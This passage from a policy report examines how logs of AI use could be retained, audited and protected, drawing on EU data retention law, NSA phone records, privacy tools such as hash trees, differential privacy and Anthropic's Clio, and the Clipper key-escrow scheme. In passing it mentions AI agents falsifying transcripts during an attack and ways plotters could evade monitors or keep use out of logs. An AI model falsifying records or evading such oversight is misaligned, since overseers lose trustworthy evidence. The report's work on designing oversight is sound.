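| IP addresses without that separation | Everyone's | Serious crime |
| Traffic and location data | That of people, places or periods chosen by objective criteria | Serious crime |
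| Traffic and location data | Everyone's, for a limited time | A serious threat to national security |

Governments have stretched these exceptions. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) cites a researcher who says that France has declared a continuous threat to national security since 1994, which makes the emergency exception the normal rule. Two of France's highest courts accepted this. Belgium chose to target particular areas, but its criteria cover almost the whole country, according to *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention* (Berthélémy and Lund, 2026). Berthélémy and Lund both work for groups that campaign against retention.

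The purposes have widened too. The EU adopted retention to fight serious crimes such as terrorism, and less than 20 years later its highest court, the CJEU, approved the use of stored IP addresses in copyright cases. France also lets investigators freeze data that companies stored for national security and then use it in criminal cases, although the CJEU has ruled that data kept for one purpose can't be accessed for a less important one. If a law required AI logs as a defence against coups, their uses could widen in the same way.

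### Plans for a new EU law

The European Commission has been preparing a replacement for the directive since 2023, and most member states support or are open to one. The Commission planned to finish an impact assessment by March 2026 and perhaps propose a law by the end of June. In July the assessment was still unpublished, and at least one influential country had reservations, according to *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026).

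Several governments want the new law to cover internet-based messaging services as well as phone companies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warned against imposing a duty on everyone who handles data now or in the future. Microsoft suggested that companies that sell only to other businesses might need an exemption. Such an exemption may be reasonable for phone records, but in an AI law it would leave out the organisations that can do the most with a powerful model.

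The CJEU may soon loosen its test. In September 2026, one of its advisers, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, proposed extending the *Hadopi* approach to all traffic and location data. According to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), a country could then keep everyone's data if companies kept each category strictly separate throughout storage and stored no more than necessary. Szpunar still thought the Belgian law in the case should fail, partly because it let companies decide which data to keep and for how long. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

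Szpunar's argument is partly practical. Under the current rules, companies may have to keep overlapping sets of data for different purposes, and each set is another target for thieves. Berthélémy and Lund reply that the Court has always treated storage as an interference, even if nobody opens the records.

### Phone records in the United States and Australia

From 2006, a secret US court let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect Americans' call records in bulk from phone companies and keep them for five years. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the program in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog with access to classified files, then examined what the program had achieved.

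The board reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack. The board thought the FBI might have found that person anyway. Two of the board's five members opposed its recommendation to end the program.

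In 2015, Congress ended bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA now needed a court's approval to search for each target, but it could also get the records of the target's contacts and their contacts' contacts. In 2017 it had about 40 targets and received more than 500 million call records, counting duplicates. The NSA shut the new program down in 2019. The oversight board later found that the program had cost about $100 million and led to one new investigation.

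An auditor of AI logs could face the same problem. A search that starts with one executive and expands to everyone who shared a project or an AI agent with that executive might soon cover most of the company.

Australia's experience shows how access to retained records can spread beyond the agencies listed in a retention law. Its 2015 law made phone and internet companies keep metadata for two years, and limited access under that law to about 20 agencies, mostly police forces and anti-corruption bodies. But an older telecommunications law let other public bodies demand the same records under their own legal powers, and dozens did, including local councils. In 2020 a parliamentary committee recommended that the government end this access. A law on AI logs would therefore need to list who may demand the logs and also block demands made under other laws.

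### Did retention solve crimes?

Police and prosecutors have long said that retained data is essential. The Commission's 2011 evaluation of the directive found that it had been useful in criminal investigations, EUbusiness reported. But countries could supply little evidence of this. The directive required them to record the number of requests and the age of the data, but not whether the data had helped solve a case.

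Germany's retention law took effect in 2008, and the country's constitutional court struck it down on March 2, 2010. The Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law then studied whether the end of retention had left gaps in public protection. Albrecht (2012) summarised the results for the German parliament in *Schutzlücken nach dem Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung*. The researchers interviewed investigators, prosecutors and judges, and examined clearance rates, the share of recorded crimes that the police solve. They also compared Germany with Austria, which had no retention at the time, and Switzerland, which had practised it for about ten years.

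The researchers could not link retention to any change in clearance rates for any type of crime. Switzerland did not solve noticeably more crimes than its neighbours. Germany's federal police had cited several killings to show why they needed the data, but the researchers concluded that traffic data could not have been decisive in any of them. In three of those cases, a court convicted the killer within a year of the crime.

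This evidence is weaker than opponents of retention often suggest. The institute could not run a controlled test, and Albrecht says only a drastic fall in clearance rates would have been visible. Suppose a country records 6 million crimes a year and retained data solves 10,000 cases that would otherwise go unsolved. Solving those cases would matter a great deal to the victims, but it would raise the clearance rate by only 0.17 percentage points, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary variation.

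The investigators gave a very different account, saying nothing could adequately replace old records once a company had deleted them, especially in online crime, where an IP address may be the only lead. One compared the internet to roads full of cars without licence plates. An English translation of the conclusions, Max Planck Institute (2022), calls this probably the most serious gap. Investigators also said they sometimes asked for more wiretaps, which are more intrusive, because they no longer had the metadata to narrow down the suspects.

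EPRS (2020), a note by the European Parliament's research service, also found no direct correlation between retention laws and crime statistics, because too many other things had changed at the same time. Maennig and Wilhelm (2023), in *Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies*, tried to isolate the laws' effect using data from 147 regions in 12 European countries between 2000 and 2019. They compared regions in countries that had introduced retention with regions in countries that had not yet done so, and adjusted for income, unemployment, age, education and population density.

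Recorded crime did not fall significantly in the first year. It was about 5% lower after one year, 8% after two and nearly 10% after three. When countries cancelled their laws, crime rose by about 4%. Property crime and fraud seemed to account for much of the change. The study found no reliable effect on violent crime.

There are two reasons for caution. First, with the standard statistical method, the same data appeared to show that retention *increased* crime. Maennig and Wilhelm have a good reason to reject that result, since the standard method can go wrong when countries adopt a law at different times, but a finding that reverses when the method changes needs confirmation. Second, the study's margins of error treat each of the 147 regions as a separate case, but retention laws are national, so the study compares only about a dozen countries.

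A newer version of the study, the University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026), covers 11 countries. It reports that clearance rates rose only slightly after retention began and that deterrence explains most of the fall in property crime. This fits the Max Planck findings, because a law can deter crime without helping police solve much of it. Maennig warns that the effect may fade as offenders learn new tactics.

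Forethought hopes that logs inside AI companies will also deter wrongdoing. The results give that hope a little support, because a chief executive with a long-term plan is more like a fraudster than like someone who starts a fight.

### What carries over to AI logs

Phone records are usually one kind of evidence among many; a burglar, for example, also leaves fingerprints and stolen goods. Investigators valued retained data most when the crime took place entirely online. The misuse that worries Forethought is similar, because a log may be the only evidence of it. The poor results from phone data in ordinary policing are therefore a weak argument against logging a developer's internal use, though a better one against logging the public, whose crimes mostly leave other traces.

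European figures from 2011 also suggest how long to keep AI logs. About 70% of the data police requested was at most three months old, and about 90% was at most six months old. AI companies typically keep business customers' prompts for 30 days, which looks short by comparison, while two years looks longer than most cases require. But fraud and cybercrime investigators often want older data because victims discover those crimes late, and a plot inside an AI company might take even longer to discover.

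After Germany's data retention law was struck down, each phone company kept whatever records it needed for billing. Some investigators in the Max Planck study thought that a well-informed criminal could choose a company that deleted its records quickly. AI customers can already do something similar by negotiating zero data retention. Requiring all AI providers to keep high-stakes customers' records for the same minimum period would remove that option.

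### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require logs from a much narrower group than the 2006 directive did. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, lending, border control and policing, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the system.

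These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, delays them to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

These logs are mainly meant to help people find faults and monitor risks. Article 12 lists what a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the time of each use and who checked the result. For other systems, a log might satisfy the law without showing who gave an instruction or what the instruction was.

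The police officer's request for profiles of protesters would probably leave a record if the department were in the EU and used a program designed for profiling in criminal investigations. A 2016 EU directive on police data offers a better model, because it requires police forces to record who looked up or disclosed personal data, when and why. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, or to research and development before a product goes on the market. Those exclusions cover much of what Forethought most wants to see.

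### Three kinds of AI log under the Court's test

The retention rulings concern communications services, and a chatbot that talks only to its user may not count as one. But the same rights to privacy and data protection apply to any EU law that requires AI logs, so the judges would probably ask similar questions about how much the records reveal about people, whether the purpose is important enough, and whether the law limits both storage and access to what is strictly necessary.

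The Court would probably reject a log of every user's prompts, because it would reveal far more than phone metadata and would cover millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything. It would be more likely to allow a log of everyone's metadata, but probably only for a limited time and during a serious threat to national security. A classifier's verdict on a prompt would be harder to justify keeping than a time stamp, because it reveals what the user wrote about. Account holders' names would be the easiest records to justify keeping for everyone.

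The Court's case law could also restrict how governments review such a log. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court allowed governments to order automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only for national security. The analysis must be temporary and use criteria fixed in advance rather than a self-learning system, and a person must check every positive result. If the Court applied those conditions to AI logs, a government could not order the kind of AI review that investigators used after the attack on Hugging Face, even though any very large log would need it. Szpunar's proposal would not solve this, because spotting a plot usually requires combining data that the proposal would make companies keep separate.

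A log of high-risk uses has much better prospects. A legislature can define the group by objective criteria, such as police forces that profile people or companies that run critical infrastructure, and it can point to a serious danger in each case. Officials also have a weaker claim to privacy in their official requests than in their private chats. The protesters named in those requests have a strong claim, however, so the law would need to restrict access to their names. The main risk, as Belgium's example shows, is that "high-risk" could grow to include every office that uses AI to screen job applicants or draft letters, and the Court might then treat the log as general retention.

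A log of a developer's internal use should pass most easily. It would cover a few thousand people at work, using systems that could do exceptional harm, so recording even full prompts might be proportionate. European human rights law gives employees some right to privacy at work, and the company would have to warn them about the monitoring. An outside body would still need approval from a court or independent authority before opening an individual's records, which would give some protection to an engineer who had asked the model about whistleblower laws. The law would also have to specify which data the company keeps and for how long. Szpunar faulted Belgium for leaving those choices to phone companies, and an AI developer would have a stronger reason to choose badly, since the log might incriminate its own executives.

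## Can use be audited without exposing private conversations?

Even a log limited to powerful users contains the names of protesters and the questions of worried engineers. Deleting the log protects those people but destroys the evidence. Instead, an auditor could learn the answer to one agreed question while the rest of the log stays private.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines *structured transparency* as arrangements that enforce preset rules about who can learn what, when they can learn it, and what they may do with it. The idea is older than computers. A secret ballot reveals the vote totals but not how anyone voted, and a bomb-sniffing dog can check a suitcase for explosives without anyone opening it.

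Handing over a log works much less well. The recipient can copy it, so the company loses control of it, and the one relevant request usually comes with thousands of irrelevant ones. A trusted overseer appointed to read everything could also misuse the records, so someone would have to watch the overseer.

Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts, which an auditor of AI use might put as follows:

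| Part | The auditor's question |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | Can I count the employees who used an unreleased model without reading their prompts? |
| Output privacy | If I publish the number of police searches, could a reader work out whom one officer searched for? |
| Input verification | Are these the records that the company's servers made at the time? |
| Output verification | Did the company run my search correctly, and on the whole log? |
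| Flow governance | Who could change my search, or open the records without my agreement? |

Privacy and verification can conflict. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the same framework to AI and points out that hiding the data can leave the recipient unable to tell whether the answer is accurate.

### Proving that nobody has changed the log

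A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called its hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a very different hash, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

A company can use hashes to make a log tamper-evident. It hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing and hashing until one hash remains. The company sends this last hash, the *root* of a hash tree, to a regulator. Each round halves the number of hashes, so a log of a billion entries needs 30 rounds (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion).

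Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that the log contains the police officer's request for profiles of protesters. The company supplies that entry and 30 hashes, one for each round. The auditor hashes the entry, joins the result to the first of the 30, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the final result matches the regulator's root, the entry was in the log when the company sent the root. The 30 hashes take up about a kilobyte. They reveal nothing about the other entries, provided the company adds random characters to each entry before hashing it to prevent anyone from testing guesses about its contents.

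A similar calculation confirms that today's log still contains all of yesterday's. An executive who wanted to remove an instruction would have to do it before the next root was published, possibly within the hour. A company can also erase an old prompt but keep its hash, so the auditor can still see that an entry existed and roughly when.

But a hash tree can't establish that an entry was true when it was recorded. A tree built from the transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified during the attack on Hugging Face would have preserved the false commands.

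### Adding noise to the totals

Accurate totals can expose people too. If a company reports that 41 people used an unreleased model in May and 40 in June, and one engineer left in between, colleagues can guess that the engineer was using it.

*Differential privacy* prevents this by adding a random number to each total before anyone sees it. The guarantee is that including or excluding one person's data changes the probability of any given result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy setting. A smaller ε gives more privacy. For a simple count of people, the usual method adds noise with this standard deviation:

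standard deviation = √2 ÷ ε

With ε at 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the published figure falls within 6 of the true one about 95% of the time. An error of 6 is negligible in a count of 12,000 but amounts to 15% of a count of 40.

The privacy guarantee weakens with every question. An auditor who asked for the same count 100 times and averaged the answers would remove most of the noise, so the system has to limit the total number of questions. Its designers must also decide whether to protect each search or everything one officer did. Hiding all 500 searches made by one officer takes noise 500 times as large as hiding a single search. The usual solution is to cap how much each person can add to the total, but this undercounts the most active users, who may be the ones worth noticing.

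A dishonest company could also report 34 users instead of 40 and blame the noise, so the auditor needs some proof that the company drew the noise at random.

### Searching records that nobody can read

Secure hardware is probably the most practical way to search a private log. Part of a chip decrypts and processes the records where even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read them. The chip produces an *attestation*, a signed statement containing the hash of the program it is running. The auditor checks that this hash matches that of the program both sides agreed on. A program that passes the check could read every prompt and release only a number.

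The chip usually runs at close to its normal speed, even for large AI models. However, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. An attestation also confirms only which program ran, so somebody has to inspect the program to judge whether it is a good one.

Encryption can remove the need to trust the chip. With *homomorphic encryption*, a computer produces an encrypted answer from encrypted records without decrypting them. With *secure multi-party computation*, several organisations each hold a fragment of the data that is meaningless on its own, and they calculate the answer together. Trask and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, while secure multi-party computation needs less computation but many more messages between the parties.

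An audit of prompts needs a large AI model to read them. In 2024 Anthropic put the price of analysing 100,000 ordinary, unencrypted conversations at $48.81, or about $490,000 for a billion. Homomorphic encryption has often slowed calculations by a factor of thousands. Even if it multiplied the price by only 1,000, analysing a billion conversations would cost about $490 million. Homomorphic encryption is affordable for simple sums, but not yet for having a large model read everyone's chats.

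A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A driver could prove they are old enough to enter a bar without showing their address. An AI company could prove that a second person approved every session with an unreleased model, without showing any of the sessions. Checking a proof is quick, but making one takes far more computing than the calculation being proved. The method is therefore much better suited to proving that a simple approval rule was followed than to proving that a large model judged a prompt suspicious.

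In the New York Times case, output verification might have kept many ChatGPT users' conversations private by proving that OpenAI had run the publishers' own search on all 20 million chats. But the publishers would still have had to specify in advance everything they were looking for, and investigators often don't know that until they start reading.

### How Anthropic's Clio works

The main working system for studying chats without reading them is Clio, which Anthropic built for its Claude models. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

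1. A Claude model reads each conversation and notes a few facts about it, such as the task the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions, and discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. Another model gives each group a title and a short summary, again without private details.
4. A further model checks the summaries and removes any group that still reveals something private.
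5. Clio arranges the remaining groups in a hierarchy, from broad headings such as writing to narrow ones such as writing a dark comedy.

Analysts using Clio see groups of conversations but not the conversations themselves. To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, Anthropic found no private information in the final summaries.

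Clio can reveal patterns that no single conversation would. It found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but when staff investigated the accounts they found a coordinated spam operation. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't establish what a user really intended or prove that a type of misuse is absent, and they say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It also leaves out trusted organisations with zero data retention, which could include some of the most powerful customers.

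### Access for outside researchers

Clio was at first a tool for Anthropic's own staff, who chose what to ask and what to publish. A few months earlier, Nicholas (2024) had argued in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the digital-rights nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, that outsiders also needed access to usage data. For example, Google had stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections, and without usage data nobody could tell whether this prevented enough misinformation to outweigh the harm to voters looking for facts.

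Nicholas proposed that users be able to donate their chats to researchers, that companies publish statistics on use in sensitive fields such as health care, and that companies test giving researchers direct access to logs with technical protections. Donation raises few privacy concerns, but the donors may not be typical users. Statistics are safe for users, but a company can choose ones that flatter it. Researchers would learn the most from direct access, which also carries the greatest privacy risk.

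The proposals were meant to inform policy rather than catch wrongdoers. A chief executive plotting a coup, for example, would not donate the relevant chats. Nicholas also left out services sold to businesses because they raise further questions about trade secrets.

In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluator METR design their own studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Each group wrote questions, Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. The Stanford group found that in over half the conversations people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. Anthropic could not veto findings it disliked, which gave the groups more independence than METR had when it assessed the company's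 research.

Nobody could read the conversations to check Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company threw out one entire set of Oxford's results because it strongly suspected a badly worded prompt had made them misleading. The appendix also warns that the summaries sometimes overstate safety problems. If a researcher asks Claude to name something wrong in every conversation, it will do so even for ordinary ones. An auditor looking for misconduct could easily write such a prompt and, without being able to read the conversations, would have no way to notice the mistake.

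The computing for each study would have cost about $122 at the 2024 price. Anthropic still found the pilot slow and resource-intensive, probably because its staff reviewed every group summary by hand. The staff redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the summaries, mainly those describing how users got around safeguards. The pilot included no customers on business plans or the API.

Anthropic also tested output privacy by giving the results to a team at Imperial College London, which spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report in *CLIOPATRA* that they recovered medical details from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio. They argue that the Imperial audit assumed too weak an attacker, while Anthropic considers this sort of attack possible but impractical against its real system. Both could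 be right, since an attacker might go to more trouble to expose a senator's chats than an ordinary user's.

Clio's protections depend on AI models following instructions to leave out private details, which nobody can guarantee. *Urania* (2025) presents a similar system that applies differential privacy throughout, so its protection rests on mathematics instead.

### Looking for one person

Unfortunately, differential privacy hides someone plotting misuse as well as it hides a patient. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a chief executive has misused an unreleased model, and asks how many people have done so, with ε set to 0.5. Any answer can be at most 1.65 times as likely if the executive is among them as if not, so it can raise the auditor's estimate from 1% to at most about 1.6%. A better algorithm would not help, because this limit follows from the definition of differential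 privacy.

Minimum group sizes have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of the 250,000 conversations it analyzed, or about five, broke the company's election rules. A tally can include those five, but if the smallest permitted group were 50 conversations, Clio would discard them before anyone read a summary. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially for future outside studies, which would help protect users' privacy but make a small conspiracy even harder to see.

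Anthropic's own practice suggests that auditing use does conflict with keeping conversations private. When it uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The company uses the research version to learn how millions of people use AI, and doesn't rely on it to identify individual abusers.

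Structured transparency doesn't require the same secrecy for everyone, so an auditor can avoid part of the problem by deciding whose privacy to protect. The rules could hide customers, protesters and junior staff but report exactly how much computing each senior executive used and for which project. They could also allow exact answers to narrow questions, such as whether anyone used an unreleased model without a second person's approval. If the answer is yes and 40 people have access, the auditor has a short list of people to ask about, and nobody has read a prompt. This is much more like using a bomb-sniffing dog, which signals only whether a bag contains explosives, than like running a survey. It seems the better approach for anyone worried about concentrated power.

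### Opening a record only after an alarm

A staged audit would work like a luggage search with a sniffer dog, where the handler opens a suitcase only if the dog reacts. Software would read every session in a sealed system and release nothing unless a session met a defined condition, or *trigger*. It would then send the auditor an alert with a case number. The auditor would need permission from a court or another independent body to read the flagged sessions, and would learn the user's name only if the text justified further investigation.

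In the earlier example, the monitor flagged about 59 of a restricted deployment's 50,000 daily sessions. Under a staged design, the rest would stay closed, but about 50 of the flagged sessions would be innocent.

The first stages of such an audit already exist in the monitoring systems that Anthropic and OpenAI built for customers with zero data retention. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's alerts contain neither prompts nor responses. OpenAI's customers can instead leave their data with OpenAI, encrypted with keys that the customers control, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

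But an outside authority cannot open these records. If the customer holds the only key, a police chief who receives an awkward alert can delete the session or refuse to unlock it. A law could require the customer to deposit a copy of the key, perhaps split among several custodians so that none could use it alone.

Choosing the trigger may be harder than building the system. If the company chooses it, the trigger may leave out executives. If the government publishes it, plotters can stay just below it, as bank customers did with the $10,000 reporting limit. If the government keeps it secret, officials could use it to search for their opponents. Trask and colleagues warn that these tools can be used for bad purposes as well as good ones. A sealed search for everyone who had planned a protest would identify those people while keeping everyone else's conversations private.

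A regulator could show the trigger in confidence to a court and to legislators from each major party, and publish only its hash. An attestation from the secure hardware would then confirm that the system was running that trigger and no other. If officials added a search for protesters, the hash would no longer match the published one.

A gap in the log, a missing approval, or a sudden jump in one executive's share of the computing could each trigger an inquiry without anyone reading prompts. These conditions are easier to define than "suspicious" text, and a government would find them less useful for hunting dissidents. But they would miss a plotter who used approved tools in normal amounts.

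### Requests that never reach the log

All of these methods rely on the records a company supplies. If an executive runs a model on a server with logging switched off, the hash tree will still be valid, the totals will be correct within their noise, and the zero-knowledge proof will cover every session in the log, but none of them will reveal the unlogged use. They would also miss the order that the chief of police gave by phone.

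An auditor can look for missing sessions by comparing the log with a meter that the executive doesn't control. Suppose the chips on the compute provider's bill could have produced 100 billion tokens in a month, but the log accounts for only 60 billion. The difference might be idle time, failed jobs or hidden use. The auditor could ask the company to explain it, but a hidden project that used 1% of the chips would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Catching it would take a meter on the machines themselves, or an employee who knew about the server.

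## Who should hold the records?

Somebody still has to store a sealed log, and somebody has to hold the key. They could read the records without permission, destroy them, or refuse to open them for an investigator entitled to see them. Preventing one of these abuses can make another easier. For example, if ten offices each hold a readable copy, nobody can easily destroy the log, but a thief could steal it from any of the ten.

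| Custodian | Who could abuse the records | Who could destroy them | Who could block rightful access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company | Executives looking for whistleblowers | Executives whom the records incriminate | The same executives |
| An executive agency | Officials looking for political opponents | Officials protecting the president | The head of the agency |
| A court or legislature | A judge, or members who leak | Court staff, or the majority party | A slow court, or a majority protecting its own president |
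| An independent trust | Trustees, or someone who bribes them | Trustees | Trustees, or whoever funds them |
| Several bodies jointly | Enough custodians acting together | Someone who can reach every copy | Enough custodians refusing |

### Leaving the records with one body

The AI company already has the records, so leaving them there creates no extra copy to steal. Congress made a similar choice in 2015, when it left phone records with the phone companies. But the company is a poor custodian if its own executives are the suspects. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that the logs required by the EU's AI Act do not have to be tamper-evident. *Beyond Training* reports that Google's Vertex AI cloud service leaves audit logs of access to data off until the customer turns them on.

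An executive agency is outside the company's control, but it answers to the president and can withhold embarrassing records from legislators. In June 2022, a report for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes how CISA kept this report on its own area of responsibility from the public for four years, despite pressure from Congress to publish it. Senator Ron Wyden says earlier publication would have given Congress time to prevent a huge Chinese hacking campaign, though this is doubtful because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through the weakness in question.

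Courts and legislatures are more independent of the president. Forethought suggests that software should flag suspicious government use of AI to congressional committees or to something like the secret courts that approve intelligence surveillance. It also notes that legislatures often lack technical capacity, and would like Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which used to give it technical advice. For now, a court or committee seems better suited to approving requests to open records than to running a large, secure archive.

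An independent trust could hire the experts it needs. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) discusses a similar job, keeping a confidential list of people who will sign a statement only if enough others do. A law firm, union or ombudsperson could keep the list, and audits and contractual penalties could discourage misconduct. But everyone on the list would have to trust one organisation that could read, alter, suppress or leak it. The alternative is to divide the power among several bodies, as the US government tried in the 1990s.

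### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that encrypted phone calls. The government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and officials persuaded AT&T to adopt it. The Clinton administration announced the chip on April 16, 1993. It offered strong encryption, but the government would keep a copy of every chip's key in escrow.

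Denning and Smid describe the system in *Key Escrowing Today*. Smid managed the program, and Denning was one of its outside reviewers. Each chip had a permanent 80-bit *unit key*, which a computer split into two halves before the chip left the factory. One half was a random string of bits. The computer made the other by comparing the random string with the key, writing 0 where the bits matched and 1 where they differed. For a key of 1011 and a random string of 0110, the other half is 1101. Comparing the two halves in the same way gives back the key, but someone with only one half learns nothing about the key, because every possible key is still equally likely.

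The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, kept one half, and an office in the Treasury Department kept the other. Each agent stored its halves on floppy disks in safes that took two people to open, with backups at a second site. Officers from both agents had to be present while technicians programmed the chips, and if one of them left the room, everyone had to leave.

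For each call, the two phones agreed on a new *session key*, and each chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field along with the encrypted conversation.

| Part of the field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's serial number | 32 bits | Tells the police which unit key to request |
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Unlocks the call |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip test whether the field looks valid |

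The chip then encrypted the whole field with a *family key* that all the chips shared. To listen to a call, the police would:

1. tap the line with legal authority and capture the call and the field
2. decrypt the field with the family key, using a special computer, and read the serial number
3. send the serial number to both escrow agents, with a certificate that the wiretap was lawful
4. receive the two halves, which officers from each agent carried to the site, and combine them in the computer
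5. use the unit key to unlock the session key, and the session key to unlock the call

The police had to erase the unit key by the end of the authorised surveillance, because the key could decrypt any other call made with that chip.

These precautions protected well against a thief or one corrupt employee, but much less well against a president. Both escrow agents were part of the executive branch, as was the Justice Department, which audited them. The rules also required the agents to release their halves once they received a proper certificate, so neither had to judge whether the wiretap was justified.

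### The flaw Matt Blaze found

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, obtained a prototype computer card from the NSA, with a related chip that used the same escrow system. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed how a user could keep the strong encryption and lock out the police.

A chip decrypted a call only after receiving an access field that looked valid. It did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the encrypted session key inside the field was genuine. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which about one random field in 65,536 (2¹⁶) would pass.

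A user could therefore try random fields on their own card until one passed, and then send it. Each test took 38 milliseconds, so the search took about 42 minutes on average. The recipient's chip would accept the field, but the police would find only random bits where the serial number and session key should have been.

A delay of 42 minutes ruled out live phone calls but not email or stored files, and 60 cards working together could cut it to under 45 seconds. Denning and Smid replied that production cards would lock up after too many bad fields, and that AT&T's phone device gave users no way to test fields. Blaze also suggested a longer checksum. At the same speed, one card would have needed about five years to defeat a 32-bit checksum. But no checksum could stop two people who both wanted to evade the system, because they could encrypt the field again or avoid sending it.

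### Why Clipper failed

The *New York Times* reported Clipper's flaw on its front page, but Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, doubts that a sounder design would have succeeded. AT&T's phone device, the only full product ever to use Clipper, cost more than $1,000. A programmed chip alone cost $26, according to Crypto Museum, while software could increasingly encrypt data at almost no extra cost. Clipper could not be released as software because the government kept its encryption algorithm secret to stop anyone from copying it without the escrow.

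Clipper was also voluntary, so critics asked why criminals would choose encryption that the government had announced it could read. Honest users had to trust officials with their keys and rely on a secret algorithm to protect their conversations. NIST asked for comments and received 298 from companies, industry groups and individuals, 225 of which EFF had collected (NIST 1994). Most commenters complained that the government had not announced the details of the escrow system.

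Clipper was defunct by 1996. The government promoted other forms of key escrow until about 2000, when it gave up under pressure from the technology industry and some American allies.

### Hacked wiretap systems

The idea returned in 2015, when the director of the FBI and the British prime minister called for police access to encrypted messages. Fifteen computer scientists, including Blaze, responded. Their paper, *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), argued that any such scheme would create a concentrated target for attackers. Security engineers normally protect very valuable keys by splitting them or keeping them offline, but the police wanted access too quickly for either method. Clipper's designers, for example, had aimed to let agents decrypt a call within two hours of a valid request.

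Abelson and colleagues also asked who would control the keys when a message crossed a border. German and French organisations might not use a product that let the US government read their data. The same problem would arise if an American custodian held a European ministry's requests to an AI model.

Their best evidence came from wiretap systems that phone companies had already installed. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers used Vodafone Greece's system to listen to about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. When the NSA tested phone switches built to allow legal wiretaps, it found security problems in all of them.

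A larger case followed in 2024. Hackers linked to China, known as Salt Typhoon, broke into at least nine American telecommunications providers. At several, they reached the "lawful intercept" systems that hold police wiretap requests, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). A joint statement by the FBI and CISA says the hackers stole customers' call records and copied information that police had sought under court orders. The hackers also compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

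The Salt Typhoon hack supports the warning about concentrated targets. But the wiretap systems were only one of several things the hackers wanted, according to a senior FBI official cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The hackers might have attacked the phone companies even if the wiretap systems hadn't existed.

Moving the records to the government would not necessarily make them safer. In February 2026, the FBI noticed unusual activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the network held surveillance data and personal details of people under investigation. The attackers got past the FBI's controls partly by using the infrastructure of a commercial internet provider's vendor. TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance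 System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) also links this breach to China, though the Justice Department named no suspect in its notice to Congress.

### Escrow of records and escrow of keys

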